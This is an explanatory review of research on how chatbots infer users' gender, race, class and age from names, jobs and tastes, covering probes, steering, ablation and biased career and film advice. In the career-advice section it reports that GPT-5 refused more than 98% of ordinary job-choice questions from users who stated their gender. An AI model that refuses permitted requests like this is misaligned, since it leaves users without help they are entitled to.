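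## Names, jobs and tastes as clues in four models

A user who mentions working as a carpenter gives some evidence about their gender and income without stating either. In a December 2025 preprint, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti tested whether clues like this change a chatbot's activations in the same way as a plain statement does. They used four open-weight models, whose names include their size in billions of parameters: Magistral 24B from France, Qwen3 14B from China, and two American models, OLMo2-1B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B.

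The researchers trained their probes on users who stated their gender, race and class, then applied them to users who gave only a name, a job or a preference. A probe trained on sentences like "I'm a woman", rather than on role-played chats, is unlikely to learn which jobs women do. If its score for "female" rises when a user mentions working as a nanny, the association probably comes from the language model.

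They also took activations from the last token of the user's own message, without an added sentence that might prompt a guess.

### Probes trained on stated traits

Each of the 2,500 training messages contains a decoy, such as a poor user's rich neighbor, to stop a probe from relying on a single word. A classifier that counts pairs of words could still use "I'm poor", although the varied phrasing and the translations into ten languages made this harder. The decoys may also create a shortcut if the other person in the message always had the opposite trait, because a probe could learn that users with rich neighbors are poor. This would raise the probe's score on messages that state the trait, but it wouldn't help with a message that gives only the user's name.

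The 500 questions that contained no information about the user came from a collection of Google searches and a set of basic Python exercises. They are more like ordinary chatbot requests than the introductions are.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti measured performance by AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For gender, it is the probability that a randomly chosen woman gets a higher score for "female" than a randomly chosen man:

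AUC = P(s₁ > s₀)

Here s₁ is the woman's score and s₀ is the man's. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. At each model's best layer, the average AUC across the three traits was 0.999 for Qwen, 0.995 for Magistral, 0.990 for GPT-OSS and 0.921 for OLMo. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.921 corresponds to classifying about 84% of users correctly, and the other three values correspond to 95–99%.

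AUC depends only on the order of the scores. A probe could classify every user as male and still have an AUC of 1, as long as it gave every woman a higher "female" score than every man. This matters when researchers apply a probe to a new kind of message, because all the scores may shift together, as seems to have happened with Gemma's age probe in *Reading Between the Prompts*.

A simple explanation for OLMo's lower score is that such a small model represents its user less accurately. Another possibility is that OLMo encodes these traits in a form that a linear probe can't fully read. To test this, the researchers trained a nonlinear probe, a small neural network with one hidden layer, on OLMo's activations, but it did not do significantly better. OLMo was the right model for this test because a model with an AUC of 0.99 has almost no room for improvement.

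Some of the test messages were much harder than the training messages. In one, a user who is six months pregnant describes a poor Black man who gave her his seat at a bus stop. The message states the man's gender but only implies the user's, so a probe that responded to the most explicit gender word would get the user's gender wrong. The researchers report that performance stayed high on such messages, but they give no separate figures.

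Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also report that accuracy barely fell over five or more further turns of conversation. Their more varied messages may have made their probes' accuracy more stable than that of the probes for OLMo 2 7B in *Reading Between the Prompts*, but the later turns of the conversations also differed between the two studies.

### Names

The researchers took the 50 most common male and female first names from US census records and wrote 25 messages for each name, such as "My name's Connor, nice to meet you". Magistral's gender probe separated male from female names with an AUC of 0.989. Its race probe separated surnames common among Black Americans from those common among white Americans with an AUC of 0.984. The other three models showed the same pattern.

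Going from a name to a gender is probably the easiest kind of transfer from stated to implied traits. "Connor" is nearly as informative as "I'm a man", and messages in which users introduce themselves by name resemble those in the training set.

A name's gender was much harder to detect in Van Koevering and Field's *It's How You Ask* (2026). They took real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters, and added an instruction to sign off with a common male or female name. Their best probe on Llama-3.2-3B identified the name's gender with 71.7% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing. Part of the difference may come from averaging activations over the whole request, since the name was only a small part of it. A sign-off is also weaker evidence about the person typing, since people draft letters for others.

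In Van Koevering and Field's experiment, names had no significant effect on the complexity of the answers, but the wording of the request did. Answers were plainer and less formal when a request used hedges, tag questions and "we", which linguists have found more often in women's writing.

Another experiment suggests that stated and implied traits can produce somewhat different directions. In *Tracing the Latent Threads*, Hu, Li and Gao (2026) trained separate probes on clinical notes that state a patient's race and notes that only imply it through a language or country of origin. In Llama 3.1 8B, the direction from notes stating that the patient was Black made words such as "black" and "African" more likely, while the direction from notes implying it made "Haiti" and "Caribbean" more likely. The direction from notes implying that the patient was white made "Russia" and "Moscow" more likely.

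A probe trained on hints may therefore learn the hints themselves, which is a good reason to train on statements, as Bouchaud and Ramaciotti did. However, Hu and colleagues studied descriptions of patients, and comparing favoured words doesn't show how well a probe trained on statements would work on hints.

### Jobs

For occupations, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used 50 jobs for which the US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the share of women and the hourly wage. They wrote 25 messages for each job and compared the probes' scores with these statistics. The table shows Spearman correlations, which compare rankings. A value of 1 means the probe ranked the jobs in the same order as the labour statistics, and 0 means the two rankings were unrelated.

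| Model | Inferred gender and share of women | Inferred class and hourly wage |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.866 | 0.396 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.823 | 0.701 |
| Magistral 24B | 0.785 | 0.430 |

The gender correlations are high in all three models. The class correlations are lower and less certain, because with 50 jobs, sampling error could easily move a correlation of 0.4 by about 0.25 in either direction. The paper gives a p-value below 0.0001 for Qwen's class correlation of 0.396, but with 50 jobs it should be about 0.004. That is still reasonable evidence of a link between jobs and inferred class, though much weaker than the evidence for gender.

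The estimates can be inaccurate even when the rank correlation is high. Suppose 90% of nurses and 10% of plumbers are women. A model that put the probability of "female" at 55% for a nurse and 45% for a plumber would rank the jobs correctly but greatly understate the difference.

A more basic problem is that the probe may be detecting the gender associations of the job rather than the user's gender. Word vectors from older systems, which have one fixed vector per word and no user, contain very similar associations. *The Geometry of Culture* (2018) used differences between pairs such as "man" and "woman" to find a gender direction in these vectors. In the vectors from Google News, words' positions along this direction had a correlation of 0.88 with people's ratings of how masculine or feminine various things are.

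A probe might therefore rank the jobs the same way using only traces of words like "nanny". One example message also mentions preparing "healthy meals and snacks for the children", which adds feminine associations beyond the job title.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's messages about jobs were all in the first person, so the job results alone can't distinguish an inference about the user from a word association. A good check would be to replace "I work as a nanny" with "My neighbor works as a nanny", much as Viégas and Wattenberg did with cars. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used decoys to train their probes to disregard other people's stated traits, and the result for the message about the man at the bus stop suggests that the probes also do this in some new situations.

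### Foods, clothes and music

The researchers next compared the probes with human stereotypes. In a survey from *The Geometry of Culture*, 398 people in the United States rated 59 items, including steak, opera and skateboards, on three scales from 0 to 100. The scales ran from very feminine to very masculine, from white to African American, and from working class to upper class.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti wrote ten first-person messages for each item, such as "I savor the rich, beefy flavor of a well-seasoned steak." Within each category, they took every pair of items whose survey ratings differed significantly and counted how often the probe ranked the pair in the same order as the survey. Random ordering would agree with the survey on about half of the pairs. Each cell below gives the percentage of pairs in agreement for gender, then for class. The last row is the plain average of the seven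 categories.

| Items | Magistral | Qwen3 | GPT-OSS | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 94 / 89 | 82 / 56 | 77 / 89 | 82 / 72 |
| Music | 83 / 84 | 100 / 63 | 78 / 53 | 100 / 90 |
| Sports | 58 / 71 | 88 / 71 | 76 / 71 | 85 / 61 |
| Food | 85 / 73 | 85 / 91 | 92 / 82 | 100 / 64 |
| Clothes | 89 / 83 | 86 / 63 | 77 / 51 | 82 / 61 |
| Names | 81 / 71 | 88 / 94 | 81 / 65 | 88 / 59 |
| Jobs | 98 / 59 | 96 / 70 | 85 / 78 | 68 / 72 |
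| Average | 84 / 76 | 89 / 73 | 81 / 70 | 86 / 68 |

Class scores match the survey less closely than gender scores do in 22 of the 28 cells. The weakest results are GPT-OSS's class scores for clothes and music, which are barely better than guessing. Its gender probe did much better on food. From most male to most female, it ranked beer, hamburger, steak, cheesecake, pastry and salad. But it made some strange errors with clothes, rating a necklace as more male than a suit, and shorts as more female than a dress.

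Some of these percentages are based on very few comparisons. Six foods make at most 15 pairs, so ranking one more pair correctly raises the score by about seven points or more. The score for the ten items of clothing is steadier because they make up to 45 pairs.

Class was also weaker in the older word vectors. *The Geometry of Culture* found correlations with the survey of 0.78 to 0.90 for gender and 0.40 to 0.60 for class. It suggests several possible reasons. The people in the survey disagreed more about class than about gender, and the writers of the texts may have too. The texts and the survey may also reflect different ideas of class, or the words used to define the class direction may have been badly chosen.

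The newer study has a similar mismatch. Its probes learned to separate users who called themselves rich from users who called themselves poor, while the survey measured associations with the working class and upper class. A plumber may earn more than a journalist and still seem more working class. The low scores for class could therefore come partly from this mismatch, so they don't prove that the models represent users' class only vaguely.

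The four models also have different weaknesses. GPT-OSS's class probe matched people's rankings on 51% of the clothing pairs, while Magistral's matched them on 83%. For names, Qwen's class probe reached 94% and OLMo's 59%. Magistral was much worse than the others at ranking sports by gender. The same procedure finds gender and class directions in all four models, but the stereotypes those directions capture differ, especially for class.

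### The link to OLMo's training text

OLMo's pretraining text is public. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti searched a sample of ten billion tokens from it for sports and occupations. For each one, they selected 1,000 passages at random, and GPT-5 labelled the gender of the person doing the job or sport, or marked it as unclear. On 250 passages, its labels agreed closely with a human's, with a kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

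The share of women in these passages correlated with the gender that OLMo's probe inferred, at 0.795 for occupations and 0.776 for sports. The other models' exact training text is not public, so the researchers used Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages, and again found that the probes' scores correlated with the share of women in the text.

This fits the idea that models learn such associations from their training text, and it is hard to see where else OLMo could have learned them. But the correlation doesn't show that the counted passages are the cause. Female nurses are common in news stories, novels and hospitals, so a count from almost any large body of text would probably correlate with the probe's scores. The models also learn from much besides explicit mentions of a worker's gender, including which jobs appear in similar sentences.

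Bouchaud and Ramaciotti accept that their evidence is only correlational. Researchers could test the cause directly by training two small models on texts that differ only in how often plumbers are women, then comparing the gender probes' outputs for a user who is a plumber. They could also find jobs whose gender balance differs between the training text and the workforce, and check which balance the probe's output matches, which would require no retraining.

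### Steering the models' guesses

The researchers also steered each model at its best layer along each probe's direction. They asked the model to guess whether the user's first name was Luna or Max, whether the user lived in the South Bronx or Manhattan, and whether the user's parents came from Nigeria or France. They collected 100 answers at each steering strength. The answers shifted gradually from one option to the other as the strength increased.

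These results show that the directions affect what a model writes when someone asks it to guess about the user. They are weaker evidence about ordinary answers than Chen and colleagues' steering experiments are, because a direction that only made feminine words more likely would also change "Max" to "Luna".

### Career advice from GPT-5

A chatbot with a memory may carry a clue from one conversation to the next. ChatGPT had stored the first names of 15% of its users by June 2024, according to figures that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite. They tested whether remembered clues change advice by giving GPT-OSS and GPT-5 system instructions modelled on ChatGPT's, with a line saying that the user does a sport that their probes associated with men or women.

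The user then asked which of two jobs would suit them best and told the model to name only one. Each of the 200 pairs had one stereotypically male and one stereotypically female job. The pairs came from WinoBias, a dataset introduced in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (2018) that classifies 40 occupations using US labour statistics. The researchers ran each pair five times. In a separate condition, the user stated their gender, as in "As a man, should I try being a doctor or a nurse?"

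When a request stated a gender, GPT-5 refused over 98% of the time and asked for more context. It did answer when its only information about the user was a remembered sport, and the job it recommended depended on the sport. The size of this effect is unclear because the paper describes its percentages in two ways. The main text presents them as the share of answers that recommended the stereotypically male job. The chart caption calls them the share of stereotypical recommendations, which for a female-associated sport would mean the stereotypically female job. The table shows how often the models recommended the male job under each reading.

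| Model and cue | Male cue | Female cue, according to the main text | Female cue, according to the caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, remembered sport | 82.7% | 62.5% | 37.5% |
| GPT-OSS, stated gender | 68.1% | 61.8% | 38.2% |

The gap for GPT-5 is therefore either 20 or 45 percentage points. For GPT-OSS it is either six points, which is about its margin of error, or 30 points. The paper's methods section also refers to stereotypical recommendations, which supports the caption's reading. Under both readings, GPT-5 recommended the male job more often after male-associated sports.

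The wording of the questions may partly explain the contrast with the refusals. The question about the remembered sport included an instruction to respond with just one job, which the published example of a question with a stated gender lacks.

The sport could also affect the advice without any guess about gender. If a model has no information about a user except that they box, it might reasonably suggest a physically demanding job, and many such jobs are stereotypically male. Because GPT-5 is a closed model, its result shows only how it behaves, not whether it has a gender direction or uses one when it gives advice.

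In another test of GPT-OSS, the remembered clue was a first name, and the user asked for a sport to try. The test used five names for each gender and 50 answers per name. The model suggested dance, hip-hop and zumba about twice as often for women's names as for men's, and jiu-jitsu, taekwondo and powerlifting more than twice as often for men's names. A name is linked to a person's fitness or tastes only through associations with groups such as men and women, so this result is harder to explain without gender. But the names could have made certain sports more likely directly, without the model first inferring anything about the user.

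Career advice from newer models also varies with gender. In *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) asked four models for job negotiation advice for candidates with identical qualifications, changing only the first name and matching pronouns. Every model recommended a higher target salary for men. The gap ranged from $1,594 in Llama 3.3 70B to $15,915 in Claude Sonnet 4.6, with GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash in between. The models also gave higher priority to remote work and parental leave for women, and to stock options and relocation help for men.

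A name is less likely than a sport to be of practical relevance to a job, so Born and colleagues' results make it more plausible that gender itself affects career advice. However, a pronoun almost completely reveals a person's gender, so their experiment is closer to stating the trait than the one in which GPT-5 remembered a sport, and it too measured only the models' answers.

The trait a researcher intends to convey may also differ from the one a model infers. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared the two for race. Where the inferred race had a significant effect on a model's answers, that effect was consistently larger than that of the race the cue was meant to suggest. This is consistent with a model's answers depending on its estimate of the user's race, but a regression can't rule out that something else in the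 cue influenced both the estimate and the answer.

Researchers could test this more directly in GPT-OSS by removing the gender direction while the model chooses between two jobs, then checking whether the gap between its answers to a user who boxes and a user who dances shrinks. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti did not report such an experiment, so their evidence that an implied gender changes career advice comes only from the models' answers, even for GPT-OSS.

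## Matched conversations and removed directions in five models

Yan and colleagues tested film recommendations instead of career advice. They removed directions from five chatbots' activations and checked whether the recommendations changed. They found these directions by comparing pairs of conversations that differ only in whether the user hints at their race, gender or age, so they did not need to train probes. They did not study education or socioeconomic status. The models, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, have 7 to 14 billion parameters.

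### The pairs and the activation contrast

GPT-4o wrote the conversations, each five turns long. In the cued version, some of the user's phrases suggest a demographic group without naming it. The neutral version has the same structure without those phrases. For example, the cued user might mention a spelling test on Friday where the neutral user mentions a busy week. Both versions end with the same request for five films.

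The cues cover nine groups: Black, Asian and White users, men and women, and children, adolescents, adults and older adults. There are 50 pairs for each group. Yan and colleagues are withholding the templates behind the cues because they could help people infer demographics, so others can't easily judge how subtle the cues are.

For each pair, the researchers took the activations at the last token of the prompt and subtracted one from the other:

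v(ℓ) = h_cue(ℓ) − h_neutral(ℓ)

This is the activation contrast at layer ℓ. Averaging it over many pairs gives a difference of means. The contrast compares conversations that contain a hint with matched ones that don't, whereas the gender directions in earlier studies compare women with men. A contrast for female cues may therefore include effects that any personal remark would have on the activations.

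To compare contrasts across layers, the researchers divided each contrast's length by the length of the activation for the film request alone:

s(ℓ) = ‖v(ℓ)‖ / ‖h_request(ℓ)‖

The result measures how far the cue moved the activation, but not in which direction.

### Choosing layers by activation patching

The researchers measured this size at the ten layers that scored highest in activation patching, the technique that Marks and Tegmark used with prompts about Chicago and Toronto. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that patching can only locate information that differs between the two prompts. For example, patching between "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" can reveal where a model represents the landmark, but not where it represents that the answer is a place.

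Yan and colleagues saved the activation at the last token of the cued conversation and inserted it into the neutral one, one layer at a time. They then compared the model's probabilities for the first token of its answer:

effect(ℓ) = 1 − JSD(p_patched, p_cue) / JSD(p_neutral, p_cue)

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and increases as they become more different. If the divergence between the neutral and cued predictions is 0.20 and patching a layer reduces it to 0.05, the effect is 0.75, because the patch closed three-quarters of the gap. The actual formula adds a small constant to the denominator, and the researchers limited scores to between 0 and 1. They also left out the 40% of pairs with the smallest gaps, where a patch could change little.

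A high score means that the cued activation is sufficient to change the prediction, but not that it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that testing necessity requires patching in the opposite direction. A high score also doesn't show where the model first processes the cue. By the last layer, the prediction of the first token depends only on the activation at that position, so replacing it must reproduce the cued prediction, wherever the relevant information came from. The method therefore tends to give late layers higher scores.

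### Which cues change the recommendations

The researchers measured changes in the recommendations in two ways. They converted descriptions of the films into vectors and measured the distance between the cued and neutral answers, which captures any change of theme. They also had GPT-4o label each film by the group it is most associated with, then calculated how much the cue raised the share of films linked to the suggested group. For Black users, these included films by Spike Lee and Jordan Peele. This second measure captures only changes that match the researchers' list of stereotypes.

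Black cues and child cues changed the recommendations in all five models, and White cues changed them in none. Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 each responded to seven of the nine cues, Mistral-7B to six and Qwen3-8B to four. These counts are slightly high because a cue counted if either measure was statistically significant, with no correction for the number of tests. If no cue had an effect, about four of the 45 model-cue pairs would still pass by chance.

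The null result for White cues might mean that the models missed the cues, or that their neutral recommendations already resembled those for a white user. The second explanation fits Panda and colleagues' audit, in which most of the models guessed that users were white when they had no evidence.

To see whether the contrast tracks the change in behaviour, the researchers correlated its size with both measures across the 50 pairs for each cue. These are the correlations for Llama-3-8B:

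| Cue | Distance between film descriptions | Share of films linked to the group |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Asian | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| White | 0.34 | too little change to measure |
| Male | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Female | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Child | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Adolescent | 0.19 | 0.58 |
| Older adult | 0.32 | 0.22 |

The correlations for Black and child cues were positive on both measures in every model. The correlations for gender cues were less consistent. For male cues in Mistral-7B, the correlation was 0.37 with the distance but −0.16 with the share of films linked to men, so a larger contrast went with a bigger change of theme but not with more stereotypically male films. When the researchers asked Llama for books or articles instead of films, the correlation for female cues with the share measure fell from 0.66 to 0.17 for books and −0.10 for articles.

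Adult cues were among the weakest at changing the recommendations, and the labels for films typical of adults were also unreliable. One of the researchers relabelled 90 items without seeing GPT-4o's labels and agreed with 93% of them for race, 83% for gender and 63% for age. Every disagreement about age was over whether a film was typical of adults or of no particular age group.

Even the high correlations are limited evidence for a user model. The researchers measured the contrasts at layers they had chosen for their influence on the answer, so it isn't surprising that larger contrasts accompany larger changes. A user who talked about sailing might produce the same pattern, with a larger contrast leading to more films about the sea. The researchers could test whether demographic cues are special by running the same analysis on hobbies with no strong link to any group.

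### When two cues meet

Real users reveal several traits at once, so Yan and colleagues also created conversations with cues for two traits. They compared each one with two single-cue conversations that contained exactly the same cues, one trait at a time. If the model simply adds the effects of the cues, the contrast for the mixed conversation should equal the sum of the other two. The researchers tested a looser version, in which each contrast can have its own weight:

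v_AB ≈ αv_A + βv_B

fit = 1 − ‖v_AB − (αv_A + βv_B)‖ / ‖v_AB‖

A fit of 1 means the two single-cue contrasts reproduce the mixed one perfectly. For race and gender in Llama, the average weights were 0.84 and 0.80, so each cue contributed somewhat less than it did alone. The next table gives the average fit over all five models and three pairs of traits. The last column shows each fit as the angle between the mixed contrast and its closest reconstruction.

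| Contrasts used for the reconstruction | Average fit | Equivalent angle |
|---|---|---|
| Both single-cue contrasts from the matching conversations | 0.646 | 21° |
| The better of those two on its own | 0.443 | 34° |
| Both single-cue contrasts from a different set of conversations | 0.095 | 65° |

The first two rows show that the mixed contrast contains substantial traces of both cues. Using both contrasts improved the fit in all 6,185 comparisons, but an extra vector can't make the best fit worse, so the size of the improvement is better evidence.

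The last row is evidence against each trait having one shared direction. The replacement contrasts came from conversations with cues for the same two groups. If every hint that a user is Black moved the activation in one direction, and every hint that a user is female moved it in another, these contrasts should have worked almost as well as the matching ones. They did not, so most of each contrast seems to be specific to its conversation. The angle is well below the 90 degrees expected for unrelated vectors, so conversations about the same groups do share a small part of what the cues add.

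Some of the gap between matching and replacement contrasts comes from the method. All the contrasts from one set of conversations subtract the same neutral activation, which would produce a fit of about 0.18 even if the cued activations were otherwise unrelated. The matching conversations also contain the same cue phrases, so the good fit could mean that two sets of phrases each affect the activations separately, without the model combining a race and a gender into a representation of one person.

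Two cues together changed the recommendations less than the sum of their separate effects would predict. In Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B, the distance between film descriptions was 28% to 38% smaller than the two single-cue distances added together. The measure itself could explain some of this shortfall, because two answers may differ for reasons unrelated to the cue, and adding the single-cue distances counts such differences twice. The share of films linked to a group doesn't have this problem, because chance can lower it as well as raise it. On that measure, the researchers found that the combined effect was almost equal to the sum of the separate effects.

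*Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* (2026) found a similar shortfall when models answered questions as a person with two stated demographic traits. The combined shift was typically 0.59 times as long as the vector sum of the separate shifts.

A list of five films also has limited room to reflect both race and gender. When Llama's user seemed to be a Black woman, the share of films linked to any race rose by 22 percentage points above neutral, but the share linked to any gender rose by only three. For the other five combinations of race and gender, the gender share rose by 8 to 14 points. Such interactions were rare. Only 12 of 405 tests remained significant after correction, none of them in Mistral-7B or Qwen3-8B.

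### Removing one trait's direction

Next, the researchers tried to cancel the effect of one cue in conversations that contained two. For each trait, they averaged the single-cue contrasts, subtracted any part that lay along the other trait's direction, and scaled the result to length 1. They then changed the activations at two to six layers in Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B:

h′ = h − α(v·h)v

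Here α is the strength of the intervention, unrelated to the weight in the previous formula. At α = 1, this is ordinary ablation, which removes an activation's component along v. The researchers went up to α = 5, which reverses the component and makes it four times as large. For example, ablation changes a component of 2 to 0, while α = 5 changes it to −8. The largest effects therefore come from this strong reversal rather than from removing the direction.

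Three models, three pairs of traits and two possible targets in each pair give 18 settings. In seven of them, the share of recommended films linked to the target trait fell significantly. The table compares these reductions with the effect of prompting the model to ignore demographics. Changes are in percentage points, at the strength that worked best in each setting.

| Model | Traits cued | Trait removed | Change after removal | Change after the prompt |
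|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Race and gender | Race | −3.0 | +2.5 |
| Mistral-7B | Race and gender | Gender | −16.9 | +2.2 |
| Mistral-7B | Gender and age | Gender | −3.9 | +5.3 |
| Mistral-7B | Gender and age | Age | −2.4 | −2.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Race and gender | Race | −9.2 | −4.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Race and age | Race | −13.0 | −4.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | Gender and age | Gender | −3.0 | +0.7 |

The largest reduction, 16.9 points, equals a little under one film in a list of five. Llama's result is the least certain, because its p-value of 0.02 is weak evidence given that the researchers tested 18 settings and chose the best strength for each.

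These rows favour ablation because they include only the settings where it worked. In four of Llama's six settings, the prompt reduced the share of films linked to the trait by 5 to 8 points, while ablation didn't reduce it. But ablation did better than the prompt in all six of Qwen's settings.

Ablation looks stronger when measured by the distance between film descriptions. It moved the recommendations away from those for the target cue in 15 of the 18 settings and did at least as well as the prompt in 16. Yan and colleagues report that ablation was up to 9.2 times as effective as the prompt in Qwen, but the two shifts were only 0.055 and 0.006. The distance can also grow because the intervention disrupts the answers in general. At α = 1, the new lists shared 76% to 89% of their films with the old ones, but at α = 5 they shared only 39% to 59%.

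The researchers used random directions to help separate these effects. The first control used a random direction of length 1 and changed very little, but there was little along such a direction to remove. They therefore ran a stricter control with a random change as large as the real one. At α = 5, this also shifted the film descriptions, so part of the effect on distance at high strengths comes from general disruption.

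The reductions in films linked to race were more specific. At α = 1, ablating the race direction in Qwen reduced the share of these films by about 6 points when the other cue was age and 2 points when it was gender, while the matched random changes did not reduce it. This is some of the clearest evidence in the study that a direction derived from implicit cues affects an ordinary answer.

The intervention did little damage to the models' general ability, which the researchers tested with 500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. At α = 1, accuracy changed by at most 0.6 percentage points. The largest drop at any strength was 2.8 points, for Qwen at α = 5.

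In three of the seven successful settings, removing one trait's direction barely changed the share of films linked to the other trait. This was true of Mistral's gender direction when the conversations also hinted at race or age, and of Llama's race direction when they also hinted at gender. Qwen's results were less selective. Removing its race direction reduced the share of films linked to race by 13.0 points and the share linked to age by 10.4. Removing its gender direction reduced the share linked to age by 12.8 points and the share linked to gender by only 3.0, even though the researchers had already subtracted the overlap between the two directions.

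An average direction for race therefore seems to carry information about other personal traits in some models. An operator who removed it to prevent racial stereotyping might also stop the chatbot from choosing suitable films for a child. Yan and colleagues propose their method as a way to test causes, not as a fairness tool.

### Topic or identity

Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate an inferred identity from the topic of the cue. A user who mentions a hobby associated with Black American culture might get recommendations for films about that culture because the model infers that the user is Black, or because of the word associations that Viégas and Wattenberg worried about. Either explanation would produce a contrast, a correlation with the recommendations and a successful ablation. Yan and colleagues cite *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, which found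 that topic predicts advice better than users' real traits do.

They therefore claim only that the cue changes the activation and the activation changes the answer, not that the model infers who the user is. Their experiment tests whether the model uses a direction more directly than Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's, but provides less evidence that the direction represents the user.

In a further test, the researchers repeated the ablation with directions from conversations in which the user stated the trait, so the directions shouldn't depend on the topics of particular hints. Removing them also moved the film descriptions away from those for the hinted group, in all nine combinations of model and trait pair that they tested. If hints worked only through their topics, removing these directions would have had little effect on the descriptions.

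But the overlap seems only partial. In eight of the nine combinations, the stated direction had a smaller effect than the direction from hints. For race in Mistral, when the other cue was age, the shift was 0.022 with the stated direction and 0.154 with the direction from hints. These tests measured the distance between descriptions at each direction's best strength, often close to 5, so general disruption may account for some of the effect. Hu and colleagues' finding that stated and implied race favour different words in clinical notes also suggests that the two directions differ.

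### Job and mortgage applicants

Earlier work had removed race and gender directions from models that assess people other than the user. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked models whether to interview job candidates whose CVs were identical except for details suggesting race or gender. Instructions against bias worked in simple tests. When the researchers added details such as a company's name and culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, consistently in favour of Black and female candidates.

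Karvonen and Marks found directions for race and gender from differences of means in a separate set of artificial scenarios. Instead of setting an activation's component along a direction to zero, they set it to the midpoint between the two groups. For example, if the components for white and Black candidates average 3 and 7, every candidate gets 5. They made this change at every layer and token:

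h′ = h − (u·h − b)u

Here u is the direction, scaled to length 1, and b is the midpoint. The differences in interview rates fell below 2.5 points in all four open-weight models tested. MMLU accuracy fell by less than half a point in Gemma-2 27B and Mistral Small 24B, but by 1.1 and 3.7 points in the two Gemma-3 models. Setting the component to zero had left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers, which shows that zero isn't always neutral.

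The same directions also worked when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network. Karvonen and Marks compared Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, with Georgetown and Emory. The scenarios used to find the directions were not about these colleges, so the transfer supports the idea that some models connect different clues through a shared representation of race. However, a model may not represent its user's race in the same way as a candidate's.

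Later hiring studies found similar patterns. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), all 22 gender biases detected across three tasks favoured women, and all 21 racial or ethnic biases favoured minorities. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tested five models on Japanese CVs and found that telling them to ignore names and gender did not remove their bias towards women.

A difference in activations doesn't always affect decisions. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) gave Gemma-3-12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant's name was typical of Black or white Americans. The model approved 27.1% of the Black applicants and 27.3% of the white applicants, yet the average difference between their activations grew through most of the network. When the researchers added 40 times this difference at certain middle layers,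 the model rejected nearly all of the white applicants it had previously approved. Pushing in the opposite direction reversed few rejections of Black applicants. Qwen2.5-14B also responded unevenly, but its decisions changed most for Black applicants.

Tripathy and Buckmann also compared applications with two different names from the same racial group. The average difference in activations was much smaller, which suggests that most of the original difference came from the names' racial associations rather than from the change of name itself. Yan and colleagues could adapt this control by replacing a cue with one that suggests the same group but concerns a different topic. If the model infers an identity, the average difference between such conversations along the trait's direction should be small, and the recommendations should still suit the same group.

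## Default guesses, telling words and biased advice in smaller models

Yan and colleagues put several hints into each conversation, so their results don't show which words changed the activations. Three posts on LessWrong, an online forum, examine this and related questions, mostly in smaller models. None of the posts were peer reviewed, and some of their results are based on only a few examples. But they repeat Chen and colleagues' method on newer models and describe individual examples in more detail than the papers do.

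### Changing one feature of a message

*What gives you away* used probes for age, gender, education, socioeconomic status and mood in Llama-3.2-3B, a model about a quarter the size of Llama-2-Chat-13B. The study took 48 neutral messages about everyday topics such as cooking and tech support and changed one feature at a time, for example by adding an emoji, introducing slang or removing the capital letters. This gave 520 pairs of messages.

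For each pair, the author measured the change in the probe's logit, w·h + b, which the probe converts into a probability:

change = (w·h_edited + b) − (w·h_original + b) = w·(h_edited − h_original)

The constant b cancels, so a probe with a badly set threshold can still measure the effect of an edit correctly. Chen and colleagues had used a similar method in 2025, deleting words to measure their effect.

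Adding an emoji moved the gender logit by 0.62 on average, compared with 0.035 for random edits. Relative to the variation among random edits, emoji had the clearest effect on gender, ahead of statements about the user, emotional language and slang. More complex grammar had the clearest effect on the education estimate, which typos and missing capitals tended to lower. Switching to British spelling or writing "I am" for "I'm" changed almost nothing.

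The phrase "As a dad of three" moved the gender logit by about 2.75, more than four times as far as the average emoji. Statements about the user may have ranked below emoji as a group because many of them concerned something other than gender.

The author also counted how often an edit changed the group that the probe predicted. Six of ten luxury phrases such as "five-star" changed the predicted SES, but only one of 16 budget phrases such as "cheapest" did. The author suspects that the model's training treated the two kinds of language differently. But these counts also depend on what the probe predicts for the neutral messages before the edit. If it already predicts lower SES for most of them, for example, adding a budget phrase can't change those predictions to lower SES.

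### A neutral message that reads as male

The starting point matters even more for gender, because the probe assigned a 0.94 probability to the writer of a neutral message being male. This table shows the arithmetic for two phrases that reveal the user's gender.

| Message | Logit | Probability of "male" |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2.75 | 0.94 |
| "As a dad of three" | 2.75 + 2.75 = 5.50 | 0.996 |
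| "As a mum of three" | 2.75 − 2.75 = 0 | 0.50 |

The 0.50 for mothers, which some readers took as a sign that the method was broken, results from the high starting odds of "male". "Mum" moved the logit as far as "dad" did, but in the opposite direction. The neutral message starts at about 16 to 1 in favour of "male". "Dad of three" multiplies these odds by about 16, and "mum of three" divides them by about 16, which leaves them even. If the neutral message had started at 0.50, "mum of three" would have lowered the probability to 0.06.

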